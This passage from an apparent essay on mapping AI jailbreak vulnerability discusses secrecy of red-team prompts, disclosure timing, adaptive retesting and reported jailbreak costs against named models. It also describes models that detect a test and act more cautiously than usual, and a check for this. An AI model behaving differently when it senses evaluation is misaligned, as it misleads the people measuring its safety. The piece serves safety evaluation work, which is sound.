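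Keeping the prompts secret makes a map harder to check. Readers who see only category averages can't tell whether the testers classified the prompts sensibly, and they can't run the held-out-vendor test, which needs results for individual prompts. An independent group with full access could run the test and publish the gain without releasing the prompts.

Some risk would remain, because an attacker could learn from even broad categories that a product is weak against role-play. This information helps an attacker less when the weakness is easy to find anyway. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, so hiding their weakness would have done little to protect them. For a well-defended system, a detailed entry could save an attacker many hours of expert work. It would therefore make sense to delay entries about strong systems until the vendor has had time to fix the failure,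 and to warn customers about weak systems sooner.

Some of the mapping may not require dangerous prompts. Helm and colleagues found that models' answers to harmless prompts predicted their vulnerability about as well as their answers to a typical category of harmful prompts. Testers could use harmless prompts to choose which systems to examine first. Attackers could choose targets the same way, but they would still have to find a working jailbreak.

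### Keeping the map up to date

Another objection is that the map would soon be out of date. Vendors release new models and change filters every few months, and attackers invent new techniques. The map should therefore date every result and mark it as unconfirmed when the vendor changes the model or its filters. The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment for the same reason.

Retesting need not mean repeating every prompt. For the model with difficulty and discrimination, the amount a prompt reveals about a system's general safety is

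$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

where $a$ is the prompt's discrimination and $P$ is the chance of a safe answer. A prompt that a system handles safely half the time is about 13 times as informative as an equally discriminating one that it handles safely 98% of the time. On one set of 1,000 attacks, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, so most of those prompts revealed little. Choosing each prompt according to the model's earlier answers let them cut the number by at least 80% on every benchmark where the short test could match the full ranking closely. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten prompts for several benchmarks.

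Short tests would show that a new version is weaker overall, but they could miss a new weakness in one category. Grok 4.5, for example, became stronger in biology but remained easy to break elsewhere. Each retest should therefore include prompts from every important category and a sample of new attacks.

If prompts are reused, a developer might train on them, or a model might detect the test and behave more cautiously than usual. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for models that failed easy prompts while passing hard ones, a pattern that can reveal selective caution. They instructed models to be more cautious on only some prompts and detected this at least 80% of the time, at a threshold that would also flag 10% of ordinary models. This check could miss a model that was equally cautious on every prompt, although comparing its results with earlier ones might reveal the change.

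Changing the prompts, however, makes it harder to compare results between rounds. Maple and colleagues report that jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 7.57 points in the latest MLCommons benchmark, compared with 19.8 points in an earlier version. They warn that the smaller increase isn't direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judges all changed. A map that used the same private prompts and the same judge in every round could separate changes in the systems from changes in the test.
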